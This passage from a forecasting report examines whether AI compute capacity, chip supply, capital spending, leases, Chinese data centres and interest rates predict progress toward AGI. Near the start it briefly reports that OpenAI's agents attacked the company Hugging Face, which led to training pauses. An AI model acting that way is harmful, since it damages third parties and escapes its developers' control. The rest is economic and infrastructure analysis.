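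Research is also becoming harder to distinguish from running models. Much of reinforcement learning is inference, and researchers use finished models to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling roughly every month. A chip that runs a model could therefore be helping a customer write an email or a researcher design the next model.

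Laboratories can also stop frontier training while keeping all their chips. In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks that summer. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause on training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools.

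The data centres remained in place throughout, so a satellite estimate based on cooling equipment would have been the same before and during each pause. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of lost progress would be only about half a point. But if pauses become longer or more frequent, capacity estimates will increasingly overstate how much frontier training is happening.

### Competition from customers

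When chips are scarce, a laboratory that uses more of them to serve customers has fewer for research. How scarce they become depends on how well the world's capacity to run models keeps up with demand. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates both capacity and demand.

To estimate capacity, Epoch AI assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of the world's AI compute, were running Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model on the ECI. A model first reads the whole prompt, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips can fetch the model's parameters and its stored record of the prompt from memory. Epoch AI calculated the time for each stage, then corrected the results using 111 measurements on real chips, which reached about 65% of their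 theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their theoretical memory speed.

On these assumptions, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second with prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion with prompts of 25,000 tokens, and only 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens. Agents typically have long prompts because they have to keep track of many files and earlier steps. A shift from short questions to long tasks can therefore use much more capacity without adding any users.

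Epoch AI's estimate of demand is much rougher, ranging from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. It is based partly on a hypothetical in which every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. For long prompts, demand could already be eight times capacity or less than half of it. The growth rates are more informative. The number of tokens companies process has been growing about tenfold a year, while capacity to run a fixed model has been growing 3.4-fold.

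If both rates continued, the ratio of demand to capacity would rise 2.9-fold each year. Starting from capacity of 6 billion tokens a second and demand of 1 billion, demand would overtake capacity in about 20 months. Demand can't stay above capacity for long, because prices would rise or customers would switch to smaller models. Token counts also don't reflect model size, so some of the tenfold growth may come from small, cheap models.

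The shortage appears to have begun. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly chip rental prices had risen about 30% that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that even record capital spending, expected to reach nearly $700 billion that year, wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, partly because some of the money pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), Anthropic usually books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter it had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at much higher prices.

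When computing capacity is short, adding more is a weaker sign of research, at least in the short run, because a laboratory with customers waiting has a strong reason to serve them first. The revenue can pay for more research later. Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for chips could mean either that it refused to cut research or that it refused to turn customers away.

### When a laboratory's share runs out

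Leading laboratories' compute has been growing faster than the world's supply. OpenAI's capacity, measured in H100-equivalents, roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while worldwide chip sales have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Neither a laboratory's compute nor that of a single training run can grow faster than the chip supply indefinitely.

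Suppose one laboratory starts with 10% of the world's compute, close to OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, and its compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold.

| End of year | World (million H100-equivalents) | Laboratory (million) | Laboratory's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 1.6 | 10% |
| 2026 | 40 | 6.4 | 16% |
| 2027 | 100 | 26 | 26% |
| 2028 | 250 | 102 | 41% |
| 2029 | 625 | 410 | 66% |
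| 2030 | 1,563 | 1,638 | 105% |

The share grows by a factor of 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, each year. If it starts at s, it reaches 100% after

ln(1/s) / ln(1.6) years,

which is 4.9 years for a starting share of 10%. With two such laboratories, the combined share starts at 20% and reaches 100% after 3.4 years, in the first half of 2029. The real limit would come sooner, because Google and Meta won't give up all their chips and other people want some too.

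Dean (2025) made a similar calculation in *Compute Forecast*, the part of *AI 2027* that deals with chips. He expected the world's compute to grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share to grow 1.5-fold, so the company's compute would grow 3.4-fold. He forecast that the leader would have about 20% of the world total by the end of 2027, a little less than in the table.

Once a laboratory's share of the industry's computing power stops rising, frontier compute can keep growing fourfold a year only if the whole industry's computing power does too. Epoch AI suggests that capital spending on AI might be around $1 trillion in 2027 and that a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. Spending would therefore have to roughly triple every year, to about $3 trillion in 2028 and $9.5 trillion in 2029, or 8% of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible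 only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

Anthropic's contracts also suggest a slowdown, though they aren't decisive. According to The Tribune, the company has committed to spend about $447.5 billion on compute and infrastructure before December 2030. If its spending started at nearly $40 billion a year and grew fourfold annually, it would spend that amount in about two years. Anthropic will surely sign more contracts before then, but the existing ones don't cover four years of fourfold growth.

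Worldwide chip sales can therefore mislead forecasters. They currently understate how fast compute is growing at the leading laboratories. Around the end of the decade, that growth could slow sharply even if chip sales kept growing at the same rate, and worldwide construction figures would not show the slowdown.

### Owning chips and having the best model

Building data centres has not been enough to put Google well ahead in AI. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none.

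The table compares chips at the end of 2025 with the ECI in September 2026. The nine-month gap is helpful because a laboratory needs time to train a model on its chips.

| Laboratory | Compute its company owned (H100-equivalents) | Compute the laboratory used | 90% interval | Best ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Almost none | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 166 |
| Google DeepMind | 5 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Below 166 |
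| Anthropic | Almost none | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 164 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Below 166 |
| SpaceXAI | At least 0.55 million | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Below 166 |

GPT-6 Astra led the index, and Epoch AI named as runners-up Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with 162. Ranking companies by the chips they own gives almost the reverse order, since OpenAI and Anthropic had the best models but owned hardly any chips. Ranking them by the compute they use matches the index much better. OpenAI was first in both compute use and the index, and SpaceXAI, which used the least compute, was not among the leaders.

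OpenAI had 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic. At the rough rate of 15 ECI points for a tenfold increase in training compute, that predicts a lead of about 2.5 points, close to the actual lead of 2. The agreement is mostly luck, because the intervals in the table are so wide that the same calculation could have predicted anything from Anthropic leading by 2 points to OpenAI leading by 6.

Google is the main exception. DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic, and its compute costs less because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. But Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding with agents. The gap may not have lasted, since Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Fable 5.2 on at least one test of practical work in November. Having a lot of compute seems to keep a company in contention, but it doesn't determine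 how the leading companies rank.

Meta shows more clearly why capex can be a misleading measure. It announced $65 billion of spending for 2025 but said early that year that most of its capex would go to its core business, including recommender systems, rather than to generative AI. That summer it changed direction, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, promised his new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute". By the end of the year the laboratory had perhaps 80% as much compute as Anthropic but still had no model among the best. A newly hired research team may need longer than nine months to make good use of the company's chips, so this isn't strong evidence that the money was wasted.

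A data centre's owner may not be the company using it, so it helps to check who rents the site. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2026, but that spring it had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. It also rents capacity to Google. Colossus 1 had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If that much capacity had moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have gone from having 1.9 times as much compute as SpaceXAI to having 4.7 times as much. Satellite images would not have shown the change, because the chips would have stayed in the same building in Memphis.

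Other large sites serve companies that don't own them, as Amazon's New Carlisle campus does for Anthropic. WTOP News' *Anthropic, Microsoft announce new AI data center projects* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta will run models from OpenAI and other developers as well as Microsoft's own.

Google supplies chips to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions* describes a deal for a million of them, starting in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) estimates that a TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. If all the chips are TPUv7s, Anthropic will get about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than DeepMind was using at the end of 2025.

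Contracts and company accounts are better evidence of who will use a site than photographs are. Anthropic's filing discloses commitments of about $161 billion connected with Broadcom, $121 billion with Google, up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI unit and $110 billion with Amazon. These four suppliers are preparing a large amount of capacity for the same laboratory, but ranking companies by the size of their buildings would credit most of it to the buildings' owners.

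### China's small sites and short lag

China is the hardest case for judging progress by capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI published a study of a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that runs on Huawei's Ascend chips. The data centre has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 megawatts. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at OpenAI's site in Abilene. Horinger is smaller than Colossus 1 was in September 2024, so it is more than two years behind the record. The gap is likely to widen. Epoch AI projects that in early 2028 Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents and Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million. A reported second phase at Horinger with many more buildings could change that, but nobody has confirmed it.

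Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. Open-weight and Chinese models are not the same group, but Chinese companies made the leading open-weight models in Epoch AI's comparisons that year, Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. At 14 ECI points a year, a four-month lag is less than 5 points. If capacity determined ability, a site two years behind would mean a gap of nearly 30 points.

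Part of the explanation is that Horinger isn't a good measure of the compute that Chinese developers can use. They also train on Nvidia chips that they bought before American export rules tightened, rent abroad or obtain illegally. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek still serves users mostly on Western hardware, and that using Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model.

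Smuggling alone could matter a lot at this scale. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of roughly $3 billion would buy about 100,000 H100-equivalents at roughly $30,000 each, more than Horinger has. Honest errors in the trade records could explain some of the gap, so it suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it.

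Even with those chips, Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, partly because of a memory shortage. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei in 2026 and gets almost three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it produces about 200 times as much computing power. By 2028 Nvidia's advantage in memory should fall to 11 times while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so it would still produce about 100 times as much.

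The other main explanation is that it costs less to follow than to lead, because a company that knows which method worked can skip most of the experiments. In 2024, OpenAI's experiments and other research cost about nine times as much as its final training runs. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the year that Denain and Wu studied, and Z.ai spent $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Followers can also train their models on answers from a leader's model. Anthropic said that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude.

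If this explanation were complete, followers would devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% when its video models are excluded. Denain and Wu reasonably call the evidence inconclusive.

The chip shortage may also have pushed Chinese developers to use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek's small training budget is the best-known example, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links the shortage to the spread of open-weight models that need less compute. This explanation overlaps with the others because efficient methods soon become public and help American companies too.

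The full gap may be longer than four months, because that figure covers only the closed models that the public can use. Anthropic seems to take two or three months to release a finished model, and adding that time would bring the lag to six or seven months. In cyber capabilities, the public gap alone was already that long.

A chip shortage may also affect how many people can use a model more than it affects the model's quality. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices and free models probably explain some of the gap, but a company without spare chips can't serve many paying customers, even if its model is only a few months behind.

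A large delivery of American chips would help distinguish between these explanations. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers what would happen if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in a single year. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so three million of them would provide slightly more compute than OpenAI and Anthropic were using together at the end of 2025. If Chinese developers then began to release the world's best models, a shortage of compute had been holding them back. If they were still four months behind after having the chips for two years, their short lag would look more like the result of copying the leaders, and forecasters would have less reason to treat capacity as a sign of who will reach AGI first.

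## Whether planned data centres get built, and what investors' money signals

Much of the capacity that forecasters expected for 2028 existed in late 2026 only as contracts, permits and half-finished buildings. How much of it they should count depends on how easily the companies can back out and how much can still go wrong before the chips run. From the weakest evidence to the firmest, the usual order is:

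| Evidence | What it establishes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Some companies want to build | They may have no site, money or contract |
| Capex guidance | A company's spending plan for the year | Deliveries slip, and the total doesn't show what the money buys |
| Signed commitment | A supplier or landlord has a legal claim | The parties renegotiate, or one runs out of money |
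| Permit | A particular site, with a size and a date | Construction runs late or never starts |
| Building | The owner has paid for the shell | It lacks power or chips, or has another purpose |
| Powered chips | The compute exists | Breakdowns |

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) set out a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, starting with $100 billion "immediately". Construction had begun on the first site when heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the joint venture had not yet signed any contracts and that OpenAI and Oracle were building without their partner SoftBank. By April 2026, however, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found active development at seven American sites, though only one was running. The sites had a planned capacity of over 9 gigawatts, compared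 with OpenAI's stated commitment of 10.

Capex guidance has been more dependable, and recently it has been too low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that combined 2026 guidance for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose from just over $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion in October. Purchase commitments extend further ahead. Alphabet reported $924 billion of them at the end of September, more than four times its planned capex for 2026.

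Permits are stronger evidence than contracts because they tie a project to a place, and they can also appear before the project is announced. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the developer Crusoe applied to build a 360-megawatt power plant in Abilene, Texas, five months before Stargate was announced. Texas approved it in six days. Anyone reading the state's air permits that summer could have known that a very large project was planned.

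### Abilene from plan to operation

Crews began clearing land for Stargate's first site in Abilene around the end of May 2024. Data Center Dynamics (2025) reported that the first two buildings were due to power up in the first half of 2025. In March 2025 Crusoe (2025) announced six more, bringing the total to 1.2 gigawatts, and expected to finish them in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists when each building actually opened.

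| Buildings | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | First half of 2025 | About September and December 2025 |
| 3 and 4 | March 2026, on the building permits | Between late May and 10 September 2026 |
| 5 and 6 | Mid-2026 | By 10 September 2026 |
| 7 and 8 | Mid-2026 | Probably November 2026 |

The first row makes the delay look longer than it was, because a building can have power for months before all its chips are running. Oracle delivered the first racks of chips in June 2025.

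The last row is an estimate. On 10 September, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that six buildings with 618 megawatts of computing equipment had been handed over to the customer, but he gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI noticed that in March building 8 looked roughly as building 3 had the previous September, and building 3 had then needed about seven more months. Epoch AI's total of 1.02 million H100-equivalents for Abilene therefore includes about 255,000 that nobody had confirmed.

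If that estimate is right, Crusoe built the whole site at its announced size in 29 months, about four months late. That is a good result for a project this large. But the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months, so a company can lose first place because of a four-month delay. Amazon's New Carlisle site for Anthropic, which runs on grid power, passed a gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

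Abilene also shows that a building can look finished before its computers are running. On 17 April 2026 Epoch AI credited the site with 600 megawatts, because buildings 3 and 4 looked complete from above. Five days later Oracle posted that only 200 megawatts of computing equipment was operating, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that it halved its estimate. One clue had been that fewer cars were parked beside those two buildings than beside the two that were running. The same month, an industry expert told Epoch AI that several buildings it had counted at Meta's Prometheus site weren't AI data centres, and Epoch AI cut the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million H100-equivalents to 1.0 million.

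Forecasters can allow for some of this. For Stargate's site in Shackelford County, Texas, Epoch AI (2026) adds six months to the completion date in the state's filings, so a building due in April 2028 counts as operational in October 2028. Breakdowns are harder to allow for. Problems with power and cooling equipment took the Abilene site offline for days at a time during its first winter.

A planned expansion can also pass from one company to another. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts. Microsoft took the extra capacity, and Crusoe (2026) expects to power up the first building of the 900-megawatt addition in mid-2027. Forecasts of OpenAI's compute at Abilene had to be cut by 900 megawatts, but forecasts of the world's total compute need not change.

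### Power and politics

Electricity is the main reason a developer with money and land may still have to wait. According to Cleanview, connecting a data centre to the grid in Northern Virginia went from taking two years to as much as seven. Ohio's biggest utility temporarily stopped taking requests. For developers who wanted to build their own power plants, the most efficient gas turbines also took up to seven years to arrive.

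Crusoe avoided both queues by ordering 29 smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines. Stargate's developers planned 6.8 gigawatts of their own generation across several sites, some of it from reciprocating engines and fuel cells. These machines arrive sooner but cost more, and few people have run them at this scale.

Planned data centres also need fuel and permits. In March 2026 New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline meant to supply gas to Project Jupiter, a Stargate site of more than 2 gigawatts. In New Jersey, opponents repeatedly held up an air permit for the engines at a data centre that Nebius was building for Microsoft. If the developers can't get a permit for a minor source of pollution, they will have to apply for a major-source permit, which would take years.

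Local opposition has also grown. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank plans a small Stargate site, has banned any further data centres. In November 2026 Democrats won the midterm elections, and investors expected tougher regulation and slower construction. According to UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, Goldman Sachs estimates that temporary bans on building could affect 45% of planned American capacity.

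Suppose the moratoriums cancelled all of that 45%. If capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, the loss would set the United States back by

ln(1 / 0.55) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.65 years,

or about eight months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because many projects would only be late and others would move to friendlier places. But the calculation treats the loss as a single event. If each new project meets the same resistance, the growth rate itself falls, and the delay keeps getting longer.

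### Why dollars of capex are not compute

Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion in capital spending by the four biggest spenders in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. Epoch AI puts the yearly gain in computing power per dollar at 30%. At that rate, the amount of compute they bought would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 (1.84 × 1.3), close to the growth in chip sales.

That match depends on prices. If higher chip or memory prices had cancelled the usual improvement in compute per dollar, the same spending would have bought only 1.84 times as much compute as a year earlier. A company can raise its capex guidance because it wants more chips or because the chips it already wanted now cost more, and the total alone does not show which.

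Some of the money doesn't buy chips. Alphabet put about 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking and 35% into data centres. The servers might be running within months, while some of the buildings won't open for a year or two, so the split is more useful to a forecaster than the total. Only about two-thirds of Amazon's $78.7 billion went to its cloud business, because Amazon also builds warehouses. Expensive power also reduces the number of chips a budget can buy. Crusoe's chief executive put its construction cost, including gas plants, at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, compared with the usual $9 billion to $11 billion.

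Leases complicate the accounts further. Meta has committed to pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, then rent them from 2029 in Louisiana and 2028 in Texas. Its partners will pay the other $33 billion or so, so Meta's capex will exclude most of the cost of capacity it intends to use. Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and other obligations that hadn't started yet. Microsoft, by contrast, counts some leases as capex once they begin. In October it cut its 2026 capex guidance from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside companies were late delivering capacity, which was a sign of slow construction rather than weaker demand.

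A chip can even miss capex completely. Google now sells complete systems built around its TPUs, and the parts for these count as inventory.

Headline figures can differ and all be right, partly because they cover different companies. The guidance of $720 billion to $740 billion is for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gets $828 billion by adding SpaceX and using the top of each range. JPMorgan's figure of $900 billion is for AI infrastructure worldwide.

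### Record spending and falling shares

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they needed to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter to meet their guidance, about as much as they spent in the third. Meta needed the largest increase, since even the bottom of its range required $49 billion in the fourth quarter, 41% more than it spent in the third. Still, the companies had already spent most of the year's planned total, and their early comments pointed to substantially higher spending in 2027.

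Data centres had become harder to pay for. In June Epoch AI had predicted that in the third quarter, capex at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate. A Reuters analysis reported by Financial Express (2026) found that the five companies spent $556.9 billion from January to September and generated $542.9 billion, a shortfall of $14 billion, compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. They cut share buybacks by 83% and borrowed heavily. Goldman Sachs counted $296 billion of hyperscaler debt issued by early November and forecast $440 billion for 2027.

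This changes which signals a forecaster of compute should follow. A company can ignore a bad month in the markets if it pays for data centres out of its own cash, but not if it needs to borrow. Market trouble first affected the neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out AI chips. CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%, and CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout* reports that their yield had reached 15% by mid-October. By 25 November the yield on its bonds due in 2031 was almost 18%.

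Suppose a neocloud borrows $1 billion to buy chips and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over five years. At 9.7% interest it pays about $262 million a year, and at 18% it pays $320 million, or 22% more. The payments rise proportionally less than the interest rate because most of the total repaid covers the price of the chips. A profitable company might survive that increase, but the greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend at any reasonable rate.

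Shares also fell steeply. The Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and lost more than $1 trillion in value on 30 October alone. CNA (2026) reports that it was briefly 20% below the record on 25 November, when the main index of chipmakers was more than 43% below its June peak. Anthropic traded 11% below the price at which it had listed the week before. The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100 recovered most of that day's losses and ended the month about 17% below its record, still 57% above its April 2025 low.

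### Doubts about returns or about the technology

Investors who sell AI shares may think AI will stop improving. They may instead expect it to improve a great deal but think its owners have paid too much, borrowed too much or face too much competition to profit from it. A falling share price is consistent with either belief, and only the first has much to do with progress toward AGI.

The evidence from autumn 2026 mostly suggests that AI shares fell because investors doubted the returns. Dell raised its sales and profit forecasts for the third time that year, and its shares fell anyway. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* quotes an analyst who said investors were focused on the rising cost of building AI, so good earnings no longer helped. Inflation of 3.8%, new tariffs and possible higher interest rates also contributed, and none of these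 depends on what a model can do. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November while shares were falling.

Those releases don't prove the pessimists wrong about the technology, because the companies had trained the models months earlier. An investor could admire GPT-6.2 Astra and still expect the next few models to disappoint. The rental price of chips would be a better test. Rents should fall if customers stopped finding AI useful and needed fewer chips, but they should stay high if nervous lenders caused companies to install fewer chips while demand kept growing.

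The fall could slow progress even if it contains no information about the technology. If borrowing stays expensive, companies will order fewer chips for 2028, and their models may be worse. In an August study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That was before the fall, but companies could still borrow in early November, having sold $67 billion of AI-related bonds in little more than a week. The fall is probably a reason to lower estimates of compute in 2028, but not estimates of what a given amount of compute can do.

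### The fibre boom

The telecoms boom of the late 1990s can test whether overbuilding reveals anything about the technology. Between 1996 and 2001, American telecoms companies invested more than $500 billion, much of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cable and other network equipment. Many relied on a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5-fold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was roughly doubling each year. Over two years, a company that believed the claim would have expected traffic to grow 158-fold, compared with fourfold under Odlyzko's estimate.

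Estimates from around 2001 put the share of fibre in use below 5%. Some of the unused fibre was sensible, since digging a trench costs far more than adding spare strands to the cable. Better equipment had also greatly increased how much data each strand could carry, much as better algorithms get more out of each chip. But the companies had still built too much. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt.

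Internet traffic kept doubling every year throughout the telecoms crash. Odlyzko estimated that traffic on American networks rose from 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month at the end of 2000 to 80,000–140,000 at the end of 2002. Someone who judged the internet by telecoms shares would have been badly wrong in 2002, and also wrong in 1999, when the same shares implied growth that never came.

The comparison supports the view that a crash is weak evidence about a technology, but it is less reassuring about what would happen next in AI. Traffic could keep growing after 2000 because so much unused fibre was already in the ground. AI developers had no such reserve in 2026, when chips were scarce and rents had risen. Fibre also lasts for decades, whereas Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. If AI companies build too much, the chips may be obsolete before there are enough customers to use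 them.

### What interest rates might reveal

Share prices are a confusing measure of belief in AGI, since AGI could enrich a company, ruin it or hand its profits to a competitor. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose watching real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. In standard economic theory the real rate r is roughly

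r = ρ + γg + p,

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. The last term, p, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone.

If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow now, so lenders can charge more. If they expect AI to kill them, they also have less reason to save. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. Expected growth of 12% would raise it to 13%, and a 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. The rate is attractive as a signal of investors' expectations because both good and bad outcomes would raise it.

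In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely over that period or investors were badly underestimating its likelihood. Real yields on 30-year US government bonds have since risen, from below zero in 2021 to around 2.5% in 2025. But central banks were fighting inflation and governments were borrowing heavily, so the rise is weak evidence that investors now expect transformative AI.

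Interest rates are also rather insensitive to moderate probabilities. Suppose investors are certain that AI will add 10 percentage points to growth for the last 20 years of a 30-year bond. People would be e² times richer at the end, or about 7.4 times, and with γ at 1 the bond's yield would rise by 6.7 points. If investors give the same outcome a probability of 20%, the yield rises by

−ln(0.8 + 0.2 × e⁻²) / 30 ≈ 0.6 points.

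That is less than half of what a simple average would give, because the bond's payoff is most useful in futures where people stay poor, and those futures affect its price most. The effects of a budget deficit could easily hide a rise of 0.6 points. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors weren't confident of explosive growth, but they don't rule out that investors gave it a one-in-five chance.

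Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly gave people more of what they already had plenty of, the value of an extra dollar would fall quickly. If it invented treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save more to afford them. People who expected to lose their jobs would also save more. The argument is strongest against the claim that markets already expect AGI within a few years, and much weaker as a way of estimating when AGI will arrive.

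### Longer projects and a slower horizon

Progress could also slow without a crash, because bigger projects take longer. Epoch AI estimates that a company can rent up to $30 million of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion of them in about half a year. A data centre costing $3 billion takes one to two years, and one costing $10 billion to $30 billion, with its own power plant, takes two to three. A project costing around $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year.

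Epoch AI applied this to OpenAI, which had around $15 billion of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, it would have $1 trillion of compute around 2030, or about 2035 with longer lead times.

Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so adding one year for each would cause a delay of less than two years. Epoch AI arrives at five years because it expects the waits to accumulate, with investors funding one stage and seeing what it earns before funding the next. This assumption has fit events poorly so far. Anthropic and Alphabet committed hundreds of billions of dollars without waiting, and OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year in late 2026. The assumption could become more accurate if the market fall makes investors more cautious. Epoch AI also allows that lead times may grow by much less, and points out that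 xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as researchers use more compute for experiments. A slowdown therefore holds back the horizon in two ways, because developers train smaller models than they otherwise would and discover fewer good methods.

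From 2019 to 2025 both compute and the horizon grew at steady rates. In the model this can happen only if the two rates are proportional:

growth of the horizon = c × growth of research and training compute.

If compute growth halves, so does horizon growth. As a check, the researchers compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the methods stay the same within each family. In both families, models trained with ten times the compute had horizons about 2.8 times longer, though the gains seemed to shrink slightly for the largest models.

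Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the estimated arrival of a one-month horizon at 50% success moves from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves at the end of 2028, a milestone due at the end of 2029 slips by one year, and one due at the end of 2032 slips by four. If the gains from compute shrink for larger models, the delays get longer still.

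The recent acceleration casts some doubt on this forecast. In spring 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A working month of about 167 hours is 3.4 doublings longer, which would take about 14 months at one doubling every four months. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50% success around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown starts. They would reach it at 80% success perhaps a year or more later, close to the slowdown, and horizons of a year or longer could still face long delays.

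The acceleration also casts doubt on the assumption of steady growth behind Whitfill and colleagues' formula. They assume, too, that compute limits research, so extra researchers can't make up for missing chips. Adding human staff to the model changes little, because halving compute growth then cuts growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Large numbers of AI systems working as researchers could change the result much more. Whitfill and colleagues deliberately exclude a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without new hardware. In that case, models could reach long horizons on time even if half the planned data centres were late.

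## How forecasts based on each indicator have turned out

People have published dated forecasts based on compute, product launches and expert judgement since at least 2018, and some can now be scored because their dates have passed. A forecast can fail because the forecaster mispredicts the indicator, for example by expecting training runs ten times larger than the ones developers carry out, or because the indicator changes as expected but AI ability does not. The two failures need separate scores, because mispredicting an indicator doesn't show that it is a poor guide to AI ability.

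### The 3.4-month doubling

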